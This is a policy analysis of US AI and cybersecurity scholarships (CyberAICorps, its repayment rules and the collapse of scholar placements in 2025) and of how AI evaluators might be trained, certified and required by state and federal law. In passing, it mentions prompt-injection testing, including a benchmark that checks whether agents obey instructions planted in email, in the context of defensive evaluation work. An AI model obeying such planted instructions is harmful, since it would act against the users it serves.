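The university selects its scholars on merit, regardless of financial need. They must be American citizens or permanent residents and study full time. Most are in the last two years of a bachelor's degree or taking a master's or a doctorate. Scholars pay no tuition or compulsory fees and receive a stipend of $27,000 a year as undergraduates or $37,000 as graduate students. Another $6,000 a year covers expenses such as a laptop, conferences and trips to job fairs. NSF will support each scholar for up to three years.

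The scholarship is in effect a loan that the government forgives in return for work. Before accepting it, the student attends a counselling session about the obligations and signs a promissory note or similar agreement.

Each scholar must also do a summer internship at a government organisation, which pays for it. In the older CyberCorps scheme, the internship lasts ten weeks. Many government posts require a security clearance, so scholars must agree to a background check.

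After graduating, the scholar must work in the AI or cybersecurity mission of a government organisation for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, must approve the job. Scholars are responsible for finding the job, according to NSF's *FAQ*, though OPM and NSF help through job fairs, webinars and newsletters. Agencies may hire scholars without the usual open competition but are not required to hire any.

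Suppose a master's student receives two years of funding at a university that charges $20,000 a year. The tuition and stipend come to $114,000, and the student owes two years of service. If the student leaves government after one year, they must repay about half of that money. The university, which may have encouraged the student to apply, calculates the debt and collects it with interest, on the terms of a federal student loan. It may keep up to 5% to cover its costs and must send the rest to the Treasury.

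### Two laws and one scheme

CyberAICorps offers scholarships in cybersecurity under the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 (15 USC 7442) and in AI under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (42 USC 18993). NSF (2023) had already written detailed service and repayment rules for CyberCorps, and it applies them to the new scheme.

The 2022 law authorises NSF to train people who will "lead and support the application of artificial intelligence" in government. It lets them work for federal agencies, Congress, or state, local and tribal governments, or teach AI in public schools.

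NSF made a narrower change in February 2026, when it renamed CyberCorps and extended it to cover "CyberAI", meaning the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. It also added an Innovation Track, which offers up to $500,000 for projects such as new courses and teacher training.

NSF and OPM then extended part of the change to students joining under the old rules. Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* describes an email telling universities that they could now admit a new scholar only if they explained how that person would learn to combine AI with cybersecurity. According to the email, students without a significant background in AI would not be employable in two or three years.

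### Fellowships, promised jobs and fixed terms

A fellowship can pay for study or research without requiring government service afterwards. This suits a government that wants more professors of AI, since a scheme that requires two years in a federal agency is a poor fit for future professors. The 2022 law allows NSF to award fellowships to master's and doctoral students alongside the scholarships.

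The government can also use fixed-term appointments to hire people who already have the skills. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) reports that the US Tech Force recruits technical staff for two-year terms and began with a goal of 1,000 people. Hiring this way is much faster than waiting for a student to graduate, but it does not increase the number of people with the skills.

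The Defense Department's SMART scholarship is closer to CyberAICorps but includes a job. Huston (2026) reports in *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships* that seven students at the University of Central Florida won awards that pay full tuition and provide summer internships and civilian jobs with the department after graduation.

| Arrangement | What the person gets | What the person owes | If there is no government job |
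|---|---|---|---|
| CyberAICorps | Tuition and a stipend | Service at least as long as the funding | The scholar may have to repay |
| SMART | Tuition, internships and a job | Work for the Defense Department | The job is meant to be part of the award |
| Fellowship | Money for study or research | Nothing afterwards | No debt |
| US Tech Force | A salary for two years | Ordinary work during the term | No debt |

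CyberAICorps is the only one of the four in which a student takes on a debt that depends on somebody else's decision to hire.

### NSF's estimate of the need

The 2022 law required NSF to report to Congress on whether the government needed an AI scholarship before NSF could start one. NSF published its feasibility study in 2024. For the study, NSF first had to count the government's AI staff, which was difficult because federal personnel records did not identify them.

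The researchers estimated how many federal employees worked on AI by using the share of recent job advertisements for each federal occupation that mentioned AI or machine learning. For data scientists the share was 46%, so they assumed that 46% of the government's 322 data scientists, or 148 people, worked on AI. For IT management it was only a little over 1%, but the occupation employed 93,377 people and so added 1,287 to the total. All the civilian occupations together came to 7,434. Adding an estimate for the armed forces and intelligence agencies brought the total to 10,444, which NSF rounded to "at least 10,000". The upper end of its range was 16,809.

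NSF checked these findings against professional profiles collected by Lightcast, a labour market data company, and interviews with 22 people in federal agencies and federally funded research centres. The method is reasonable for a rough count. However, a job advertisement can mention machine learning even when it isn't a large part of the work, and many AI workers may hold posts that were advertised without mentioning it.

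NSF forecast 2028 hiring by adding the expected growth in AI staff to the number of departing staff agencies would need to replace. It then counted only hires at the grades that recent graduates usually enter, which made up about half of the total.

| | Moderate growth | Accelerated growth |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth in federal AI staff, 2023 to 2028 | 17.6% | 100% |
| Recent graduates needed in 2028 | 393–586 | 1,248–1,861 |
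| Recent graduates expected without a scholarship | 329 | 329 |
| Estimated shortfall | 178–308 | 919–1,532 |

The 17.6% figure is an official projection for data scientists across the American economy, not a forecast for the government. The 100% figure is an assumption that the federal AI workforce will double. The range of roughly 400 to 1,900 graduates therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how much AI work the government will choose to do.

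The supply figure of 329 is also uncertain. NSF estimated that about 6,600 citizens and permanent residents would earn relevant degrees in 2028 and assumed that 5% of them would join the government. The 5% is the share of computer science graduates of all ages who worked in government in 2022. New graduates might join at a quite different rate.

Under moderate growth, the whole shortfall is among people with master's degrees and doctorates. NSF expected 244 new graduates with bachelor's degrees and a need for no more than 193, so a scholarship aimed at undergraduates would add people where the government already had enough. This conclusion needs some caution because the study estimates in one place that about a fifth of the suitable openings are for people with new doctorates, and in another that two-thirds are.

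The study also predates the federal workforce cuts of 2025. Nextgov/FCW reports that the Trump administration pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cybersecurity workers. The cuts weaken the forecast by more than the smaller starting workforce would suggest, because NSF assumed that agencies would replace people who leave. By a rough calculation from NSF's figures, these replacements make up about three-fifths of the hiring in the moderate scenario, but in 2025 many agencies were trying to eliminate such posts. However, agencies that lost their experts may now need graduates more than before, even if they have no permission to hire.

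### What 14 awards can pay for

In July 2026, NSF announced the first CyberAICorps awards, to 14 universities. The announcement did not include the size of the awards or the number of scholars, but NSF's budget rules allow an estimate of the maximum number of scholars the awards could support.

A graduate student's yearly cost is the $37,000 stipend, the $6,000 allowance and tuition. The university can also ask for up to $12,000 per student for other costs, such as staff time. NSF compares each tuition budget with what similar students pay but sets no dollar limit, so the tuition figures below are assumptions. Each scholar receives two years of support.

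| Scholar | Assumed tuition | Cost per year | Scholars per full award | Scholars from 14 full awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | $12,000 | $57,000 | 21 | 294 |
| Graduate | $20,000 | $75,000 | 16 | 224 |
| Graduate | $50,000 | $105,000 | 11 | 154 |

If a university claimed none of the optional $12,000, the number of scholars in the middle row would rise from 16 to 19. The number would fall if some scholars needed three years.

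A typical project supports two groups of students who start a year apart. If the first group began in autumn 2026, it would graduate in 2028, the year of NSF's forecast. On the middle row's assumptions, about 112 people would graduate that year, or 19 to 28% of the graduates needed under moderate growth and 6 to 9% under accelerated growth. More than 600 scholars from the older scheme were still studying in April 2026, but most were training for cybersecurity jobs, which NSF's forecast for AI staff excludes.

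NSF could get closer to the target by making more awards. It expects to fund up to 25 projects a year if it has the money. If all 25 were full scholarship awards, they would support about 400 graduate students and cost $62.5 million. That many students would roughly match the low end of the moderate forecast, if the government had jobs for them.

The need for evaluators is much smaller than the need for AI staff in general, and NSF did not estimate it separately. CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for only a few dozen specialists, so CAISI could hire at most a handful of new graduates a year, fewer than the 16 scholars from a single award. Unless its budget grows, most scholars who want to evaluate AI will have to do so at agencies that buy and use it, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs.

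### Does the syllabus teach evaluation?

Universities must choose either cybersecurity or AI as the focus area for their scholars, who take at least four courses in that subject and two in the other. The AI area is also about security, since NSF describes its purpose as preparing AI professionals to protect AI systems and infrastructure.

A scholar could satisfy the AI area with courses in machine learning, language models, computer vision and robotics, followed by network security and cryptography. None of these courses has to cover how to tell whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, or how to estimate the uncertainty in its score. A university could include a course on evaluation among the four AI courses, but NSF doesn't require one.

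Security training teaches some of the skills that AI evaluation requires. A graduate who understands how attackers plant instructions in an email would be well prepared to build a test like *OS-Harm*, which checks whether an AI agent obeys them. CyberAICorps may be among the best public schemes for preparing people to do cyber evaluations and red teaming.

It is much weaker preparation for testing whether a hospital's AI system leaves allergies out of its summaries, where there is no attacker and the hard part is measurement.

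The titles of the 14 projects suggest a similar emphasis. Several universities, including Arizona State and the University of Texas at El Paso, plan to train cybersecurity workers who use AI. Vanderbilt's project on "secure and trustworthy AI" and the University of Central Florida's on secure AI in space, defence and simulation seem closer to examining AI systems themselves. No title mentions evaluation, testing or measurement. Titles are poor evidence of what students learn, and the mentored research that scholars must also do could easily involve an evaluation. Still, a university that had built its programme around evaluation would probably have mentioned it in the title.

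NSF's original plan, set out in the 2024 study, was to concentrate on security in the first year and then train general AI specialists, data engineers and people who could apply AI in a particular field. But NSF used the same security-based focus areas for both of its 2026 scholarship competitions, including the one for awards in the 2027 budget year. The broader scholarships will therefore come later than planned, if at all.

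Interviewees from three federal agencies told NSF that they would increasingly need people who could test and validate AI systems. One suggested a central team of evaluators to advise smaller agencies, which could not each employ their own.

NSF could respond without a new law by adding evaluation as a focus area or requiring one of the four AI courses to cover test design and measurement. The Innovation Track could pay a university to write such a course and share it with the others. The 2022 law also requires NSF to coordinate its AI scholarships with NIST, whose scientists could help decide what the course covers. NSF's call for proposals, however, names only OPM and the Department of Homeland Security as partners in running the scheme.

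### The placement failure of 2025

CyberCorps scholars used to meet federal employers at a large job fair in Washington every January. In February 2025, scholars began to receive emails cancelling job offers from agencies that included NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services. In August, the organisers told universities that they had cancelled the next fair. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* explains that, for many scholars, the managers who had supervised their internships and might have hired them had also left government.

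Scholars have 18 months after finishing their studies to find a job that OPM approves. If they miss the deadline, the scholarship becomes a loan. One student at Indiana University, who already owed more than $100,000 for an undergraduate degree, faced another $150,000 of debt. A student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, who had left a ten-year corporate career to join the scheme, said the terms of the agreement had changed.

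The formal terms had not changed, because the government had never promised anyone a job. But it had hired most of the scholars for two decades, and students reasonably treated this record as part of the offer.

CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that students received little help finding jobs. One waited for hours in the queue for a virtual job fair, then learned that the agency had no openings. Another said that most of the jobs at a September fair would not have counted towards the service requirement. In July, OPM had advised scholars to "get creative" and look for state and local jobs, which were also scarce, and reminded them that working for a government contractor would not count.

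About 250 scholars organised privately to seek legal help and lobby Congress. Their other options were unattractive. They could start a doctorate, which would only postpone the obligation, or join the armed forces. Those who could find a well-paid private job could take it and repay the loan. One scholar got permission to do research at a university instead of government work.

The journalists spoke to a few scholars, most of them anonymous and probably among the worst affected, so their accounts cannot show what share of scholars failed to find work. But OPM's own figures confirm that the problem was widespread. OPM's *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026), a set of slides from April, lists over 700 scholars seeking placement, more than the number still in school.

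The damage to the scheme may outlast the hiring freeze. Professors recommend students for it, and a former White House official told Route Fifty that they may stop if their students end up in debt. The administration also proposed cutting the scheme's budget by 65% for 2026. Students choosing between CyberAICorps and an ordinary loan now have good reason to ask whether government agencies will be hiring in two years.

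### The relief so far

In November 2025, OPM announced it would work with NSF on a "mass deferment" of the deadline once that autumn's government shutdown had ended. OPM also said it had not yet sent any scholar into repayment. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) reports that OPM did not say how long the extension would last. The length matters because the ordinary deadline for someone who graduated in May 2025 would have been November 2026.

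A deferment helps only if jobs become available. MeriTalk's *CISA Opens 100 Cyber Roles for Students Through CyberCorps Program* reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyberdefence agency, offered 100 places in December 2025, including internships and jobs for graduates. Applications were due by 27 February, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). CISA then dropped its plans for summer interns during another shutdown, this time of its parent department. Nextgov/FCW thought the agency might reverse that decision once its funding resumed.

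OPM and NSF also suspended the target of placing about 70% of scholars in federal jobs and the rest in state, local and academic posts. The email to universities acknowledged that this was not achievable in the near term. Suspending the target allows more scholars to complete their service outside the federal government, which could help states that are starting to regulate AI, although it does not create any jobs there.

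In June 2026, OPM's director urged agencies to hire from OPM's already vetted candidates before advertising new posts. *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) lists 549 CyberCorps scholars as available for entry-level work. This is fewer than the 700 or more in April, but the two figures may count different groups, so the fall doesn't prove that 150 scholars found jobs. The memo also lists 911 US Tech Force candidates for more senior posts. Managers allowed to fill only one vacancy might well prefer these more experienced candidates to CyberCorps scholars.

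### What a 92% placement rate can show

OPM's slides give CyberCorps a placement rate of 92% as of August 2025, but OPM does not say which scholars the rate covers. Agencies were withdrawing offers that year, and if the rate covers everyone since 2001, a recent collapse in placements would barely lower it. For example, if 95% of 5,000 earlier scholars had found qualifying jobs but only half of the latest 600 had, the overall rate would still be 90%.

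Placement figures for each year's intake are more useful. NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) has appendices on placement by year of enrolment, the agencies that hired scholars, and students released from their obligations. August 2025 was also too early for a final count, because that spring's graduates still had more than a year to find work.

OPM's slides contain no figure for retention, the share of scholars who stay in government. Retention during the required service would be a weak measure, because leaving early can cost a scholar tens of thousands of dollars. A better measure is how many remain two or three years after their required service ends. The 2022 law requires NSF to publish how long its AI scholars stay in their jobs, and the 2024 study proposed to survey them for eight years after their service ended. The first CyberAICorps scholars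 will not complete their service until about 2030.

Even perfect records of placement and retention could not show how much difference the scholarship makes, because they do not show who would have entered government without it. Some scholars told CyberScoop that they had always wanted to work for the government, while others had never considered it and joined to pay for their education. Suppose 100 scholars cost $150,000 each and 92 of them enter government, a placement rate of 92%. If 30 of the 92 would have done so anyway, the scheme has added 62 people at about $240,000 each. If 70 would have, it has added only 22, at about $680,000 each.

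NSF needs a comparison group to tell these cases apart. Applicants who narrowly missed an award would be much better than computer science graduates in general, because people who apply for a public service scholarship are unusually interested in public service. If a university had 30 suitable candidates for 16 places, it could also choose among them by lottery and follow all 30. Each university already has to evaluate its own project, so NSF could ask for this without creating a new system.

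The comparison would also help NSF judge the cost. A graduate scholar whose tuition is $20,000 costs about $75,000 for each year of study and owes one year of service in return. An agency might achieve as much by offering new recruits that money as a bonus, though this would not train anyone.

### Who should carry the risk?

The repayment rule is meant to stop scholars from taking the money and joining a company, but it is least effective on the scholars the government most wants to keep. A company that pays research engineers more than $300,000 a year could cover a $114,000 debt as part of a job offer. A scholar with no such offer and no government job has to repay the same amount from a much lower income. In 2025 the rule mainly threatened scholars who were trying to meet their service requirement.

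The scholars suggested that the government could waive repayment for anyone who had looked for a qualifying job and failed to find one, or offer a scholarship only when a job was waiting, as the SMART scheme is meant to do. One participant thought the government should consider ending the scholars' own scheme if it could not meet its obligations.

A waiver would be the easiest to introduce. In its 2024 study, NSF already planned to excuse AI scholars when service was impossible or repayment would cause extreme hardship, including economic hardship. But each scholar would have to apply, and officials might refuse. A fixed rule would be fairer. For example, NSF could cancel the debt of anyone who had applied for a set number of suitable jobs within 18 months. Some scholars might apply half-heartedly to escape the service requirement, so OPM would need to check that they had not turned down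 a reasonable offer.

Guaranteeing a job gives stronger protection and would also force agencies to decide in advance what they need. If CAISI or the Department of Veterans Affairs had to reserve a post for an evaluator, it would have a reason to tell the university what that evaluator should learn. But agencies rarely know their budgets two or three years ahead, so they would probably sponsor fewer students. A department could also keep its promise of a job only if it still had the money.

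NSF could reduce the risk by accepting a wider range of employers. It reads the 2022 law as letting AI scholars serve in federally funded research and development centres. The 2024 study found that these centres and the organisations that run them advertised about three times as many AI jobs as the government did, including roughly 800 a year open to recent graduates. NSF nevertheless planned to limit how many scholars could work there, because the law gives priority to federal agencies. Relaxing that limit during a hiring freeze would keep scholars in public work and out of debt. Some centres would also give them better experience of testing AI than an ordinary IT department could.

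Congress may soon be able to settle these questions, because the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would also fund scholarships. More scholarships would do little for evaluation if recipients studied only security or could not find government jobs in which to complete their service. A rule on what happens to recipients when agencies stop hiring would cost nothing in a normal year and would give students a reason to trust the scholarships again.

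## Evaluator skills, credentials and the demand created by law

A scholarship can pay for a degree in AI or cybersecurity, but most evaluations need skills from several degrees. The need is becoming more urgent because Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors from January 2028. Many students who enrolled in autumn 2026 will still be at university then.

### What an evaluation team must be able to do

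Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses, and wants to know how often the assistant recommends a dangerous dose. The evaluation involves at least six kinds of work.

| Task | What it means for the dose assistant | Who usually learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Choosing questions like those nurses ask, including rare but risky ones | Measurement scientists |
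| Running the model | Fixing the version and settings, and recording every answer | Software engineers |
| Attacking it | Entering mistyped weights, or notes that contain false instructions | Security specialists |
| Analysing the results | Estimating the error rate and its uncertainty | Statisticians |
| Knowing the field | Telling an unusual dose from a dangerous one | Pharmacists and nurses |
| Studying users | Finding out whether tired nurses check the answers | Social scientists |

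No single degree covers all six. A pharmacist may never have run a language model, and a computer scientist may not know that a normal adult dose can kill a child. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to work in mixed teams, sometimes with people who know the particular place or community.

Mistakes can also arise when two specialists' work is combined. If the pharmacist writes the correct answers as daily doses and the engineer's grading program treats them as single doses, the program will mark safe answers as dangerous. Somebody on the team has to know enough about both jobs to notice the mismatch.

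The team must also recognise when its evidence supports no conclusion. Suppose the assistant answers 300 test questions without recommending a dangerous dose. If 1% of its answers were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent questions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. If the hospital's nurses ask 2,000 questions a day, that rate could mean nearly 20 dangerous answers daily.

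The evidence is much weaker for children if only 12 of the 300 questions were about them. Twelve safe answers are compatible with a true rate of unsafe answers of up to 22%. The team should report that it does not know whether the assistant is safe for children, even though the hospital would prefer a pass or a fail. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be free to report insufficient evidence as a finding, partly so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

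### How people judge evaluators now

A hospital that wants to hire such a team has little information with which to judge it. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies. Three indicated that people judge evaluators mainly by informal impressions of their work and reputation. Another said that reports often leave out how an organisation chose and trained its evaluators because some writers lack the time and others believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

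Staufer and colleagues also examined 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside evaluators produced on frontier systems between 2023 and 2025. Twelve gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. Three reports covered how the organisation selected people, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but these tended to describe the people hired for comparison with the AI rather than the evaluators.

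The researchers scored what each report disclosed, not how well the evaluators worked, and ten interviews are a small sample. But other evidence also suggests that the title of AI auditor means little by itself. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2022 survey of the field in which only 37% of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

A frontier developer whose staff know most of the leading evaluators can reasonably choose one by reputation. Reputation is much less useful to a hospital with no such contacts, and relying on it makes it hard for a capable new firm to win its first client.

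### Four ways to show competence

*Coursework* can show that someone understands the principles. An examiner could give students the results of the dose test and ask what the hospital can conclude about children. But a student can pass such an exam without having dealt with a model that crashes halfway through a test or a client who wants a more favourable result.

*Supervised practice* covers these problems. A trainee does part of a real evaluation, and an experienced evaluator checks the decisions. The training's quality depends heavily on the supervisor, who may also pass on the shared outlook that worries critics of the field.

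A *proficiency test* checks an evaluator's work on a case whose answer the examiner already knows. Forensic laboratories give their staff such tests, and Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take them too. Where possible, the examiner would hide the tests among ordinary work, because people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

For AI, an examiner could prepare two copies of the dose assistant and alter one so that it recommends ten times the right dose whenever a patient's weight is in pounds. A cooperating hospital would then hire the evaluator to test both, as if they were ordinary products. Without the unaltered copy, an evaluator who condemned every system would pass the examination.

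Such a test needs many cases. An evaluator who finds nine flaws out of ten has a measured success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Ten full evaluations might take a year, so most blind tests would have to use shorter tasks. For example, an examiner could slip conversations with known errors into a batch the evaluator was already marking. Even a good result would show only that the evaluator can find the kinds of flaw the examiner thought of.

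*Certification* combines some or all of this evidence into a credential that a client can check. Renewal is important because the field changes so quickly. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose credentials Kalkar and colleagues use as a model, requires holders of its main privacy certificate to renew it every two years.

### Certifying people and accrediting auditors

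Kalkar and colleagues propose a credential for individuals, the Certified Evaluation Professional. Holders would renew it periodically and could specialise in a sector or region, so a hospital could look for someone with a medical specialism. An independent body would have to approve the organisation that issued the certificates. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed bodies that check AI systems against set requirements, would keep their status only if their staff held current certificates.

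In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, with several tiers and speciality endorsements. They describe these auditors as for-profit and non-profit organisations, so the programme seems to be mainly for firms. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, would check the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards.

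A client such as a hospital could use both kinds of credential. A personal certificate shows that a particular statistician knows how to analyse a test, and the statistician can take it to another employer. A firm's accreditation can cover matters that no individual controls, such as how the firm stores patients' records and whether managers can change a finding.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance for audits, ranging from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to a highest level where the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, but the top two are not yet feasible. If accreditation tiers followed these levels, nobody could yet qualify for the top two by performing audits at those levels.

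The two proposals differ on who would create the credential. Brundage and colleagues would have the evaluation field create it, and several of them work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Future candidates would therefore help write their own exam, although the separate overseer would limit this conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues want certification to take place outside the IVOs, because an organisation cannot credibly certify its own staff. They also acknowledge that neither the criteria for certifying AI evaluators nor the institutions to apply them exist yet.

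### Which laws compel an evaluation?

Legislators have moved faster than the bodies that certify evaluators. Some laws create demand for evaluators by requiring developers to hire them, while others only regulate the evaluators.

#### Illinois

Illinois signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the requirement to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company whose models all used less computing would not need an audit, however capable the models were.

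The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. An auditor could probably do much of this by reading records and interviewing staff, without designing a new test or attacking a model. The work is therefore more like auditing a company's accounts than testing the dose assistant.

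The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm that hired a few such experts might well qualify. The law does not set up a licence or an exam, so the developer chooses an auditor and would have to defend that choice if the state challenged it. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

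Each audit report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact parts for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Unless developers heavily redact the details about people, conflicts and methods, the reports will supply much of the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing.

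#### California and Connecticut

California passed two laws in September 2026. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The criteria must take account of an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk and its independence. The 2028 deadline applies to the agency's criteria, so the first designations could come later, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the deadline for organisations to obtain the designation.

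The act does not require developers to hire an IVO, but an earlier version would have given them a strong reason to. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise. In the final version, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in such a case.

The second law regulates a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without joining a public register, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a developer or user needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must pay a yearly fee and follow rules on independence, and the public can report misconduct. These rules govern conduct more than skill, so registration will not prove that an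 auditor can design a good test.

Legislators also weakened one of the rules on independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way.

Under *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations for an IVO pilot, which a policy institute will then evaluate (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that companies can choose whether to take part, and that those that pass gain some support in civil lawsuits. The pilot could produce useful evidence on how to choose evaluators, but with at most five organisations and voluntary participation, it will not require many new staff.

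#### The federal proposals

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have CAISI license IVOs and require large frontier developers to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The IVO would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Judging the framework is much harder, because an auditor cannot do it just by comparing the company's conduct with its promises.

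The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months. Neither proposal is law. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that the discussion draft drew criticism from Democrats for overriding state laws and from Republicans who feared that regulation would harm innovation.

| Law or proposal | Must developers have an evaluation? | Does it license or register evaluators? | Key date |
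|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | No | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, if they apply | January 2028, for the criteria |
| California AB 1405 | No | Yes, for covered audits | January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Yes, up to five in a pilot | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | No, it orders a study of IVOs | Enacted in 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | No | Yes, if they apply | Not law |
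| Great American AI Act | Yes | Yes | Draft |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Yes, every six months | Yes | Not law |

Illinois is therefore the only state in the table with a firm date for compulsory work. That date could still change, because the discussion draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. However, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that the California laws were building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a list of approved evaluators.

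### From enrolment to the first audits

Illinois legislators postponed the start date from 2027 to 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives the field roughly a year and a half from the law's passage to build expertise. A student who enrolled in September 2026 would have about 16 months before the start date.

| Date | What the laws require | Who finishes, having enrolled in autumn 2026 |
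|---|---|---|
| Summer 2027 | Most of the Illinois act is in force, but not the audits | Students on one-year master's degrees |
| January 2028 | Illinois audits become compulsory; California's IVO criteria are due | Nobody new |
| Summer 2028 | Auditors may be at work in Illinois | Students on two-year master's degrees |
| January 2029 | California requires covered auditors to register | Nobody new |
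| Summer 2030 | | Students on four-year bachelor's degrees and doctorates |

The first Illinois audit reports may not appear until late 2028. Developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, but the act sets no date for the finished report. The requirement to publish and follow a safety framework starts the same day, so an auditor starting in January would have little to check.

Graduates of two-year master's courses could therefore join some of the first audits as junior staff, but they could hardly lead them, because the law requires demonstrated competence. Most of the people who lead the first audits must already be working. Students with government service scholarships would not be available to a private auditor until they had completed their service or repaid the money.

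The number of people required may be quite small. Suppose the law covers ten developers and each annual audit takes eight people three months. That is 240 months of work a year, or 20 full-time jobs, although 80 people would be needed at once if every audit took place in the same quarter. Assessments every six months, as in the FRONTIER AI Act, would double the yearly total.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 British government estimate that the country's AI assurance firms employed more than 12,500 people. The shortage is probably of people with experience of frontier models rather than people who can do some kind of AI checking, and a new degree would be a slow way to supply that experience.

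Short courses for people from neighbouring professions look more promising. A financial auditor already knows how to test a company's records and deal with an uncooperative manager, but may need several months to learn how developers train and test models. A security tester has almost the opposite needs. Both would still need supervised practice. If 20 experienced evaluators each supervised two trainees at a time, for six months each, they could prepare 80 people in a year. But if each trainee took a fifth of a supervisor's time, the supervisors would have 40% less time for their own evaluations.

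Secondments can spread the work of supervision between organisations. A government testing institute could take in an accountant for six months and send a cyber specialist to an auditing firm. High turnover is a problem for such institutes, but some of the people who leave could become auditors.

Secondees from AI developers would bring the most relevant experience but also the most serious conflicts of interest. The Illinois act bars financial interests between the developer and its auditor, but it seems to require only disclosure for individual members of the audit team. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds shares in the company being assessed, or whose immediate family does.

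*Audit Cards* shows that people can also contribute while they are still learning. Staufer and Yang did the study on stipends from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which supports new researchers in AI safety. The programme teaches research rather than auditing, but a similar one could place trainees on real audits.

Degrees remain worthwhile for the longer term. A student who starts a doctorate in measurement in 2026 will miss the first Illinois audits but could help improve those in 2031. Students do risk training for a market that depends on a few laws. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluation capacity follows funded demand. If they are right, Congress could do more to discourage new evaluators by overriding the Illinois law than universities could do to attract them.

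### Is it too early to certify evaluators?

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, called the state's register of AI auditors "premature". According to the news site Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that there are no objective standards for judging these auditors, so a register would encourage audits of doubtful quality. A supporter of the bill replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered AI auditors could earn similar trust. The comparison with accounting slightly favours the Chamber's position, because financial auditors have agreed standards, which AI auditors mostly lack.

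Setting standards now is also risky, because an exam built around today's benchmarks could keep evaluators using them after they stop being informative. Even a two-year renewal period might be too long, since a benchmark such as SuperGLUE can become outdated sooner. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading developers' model releases at about two months, so 12 new models might appear between exams two years apart.

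Certification could also shut out small evaluators, because much of its cost does not depend on a firm's size. If fees and record-keeping cost every firm $50,000 a year, they would take 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns $500,000 and 0.1% for one that earns $50 million. California's register may add to large firms' advantage by excusing licensed accountants from some of its rules on reporting and independence if they meet certain conditions. The state has a sensible reason for this exemption, since its accountancy board already regulates them, but a two-person red-teaming firm will not have it.

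Kalkar and colleagues reply that designation should come in stages. At first, the authorities would check only an organisation's technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and quality control procedures, all of which they can verify now. They would require validated test methods later, as researchers developed them. Until then, an IVO would have to tell its client when no reliable method existed for a question.

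The requirements would also depend on an organisation's size. A small IVO might need only written procedures and declarations of conflicts of interest, while a large one would need a compliance team. Each designation would cover a particular kind of work, so a firm designated to assess AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to test cyber abilities. Small specialists could join a larger team, with one organisation responsible for the result.

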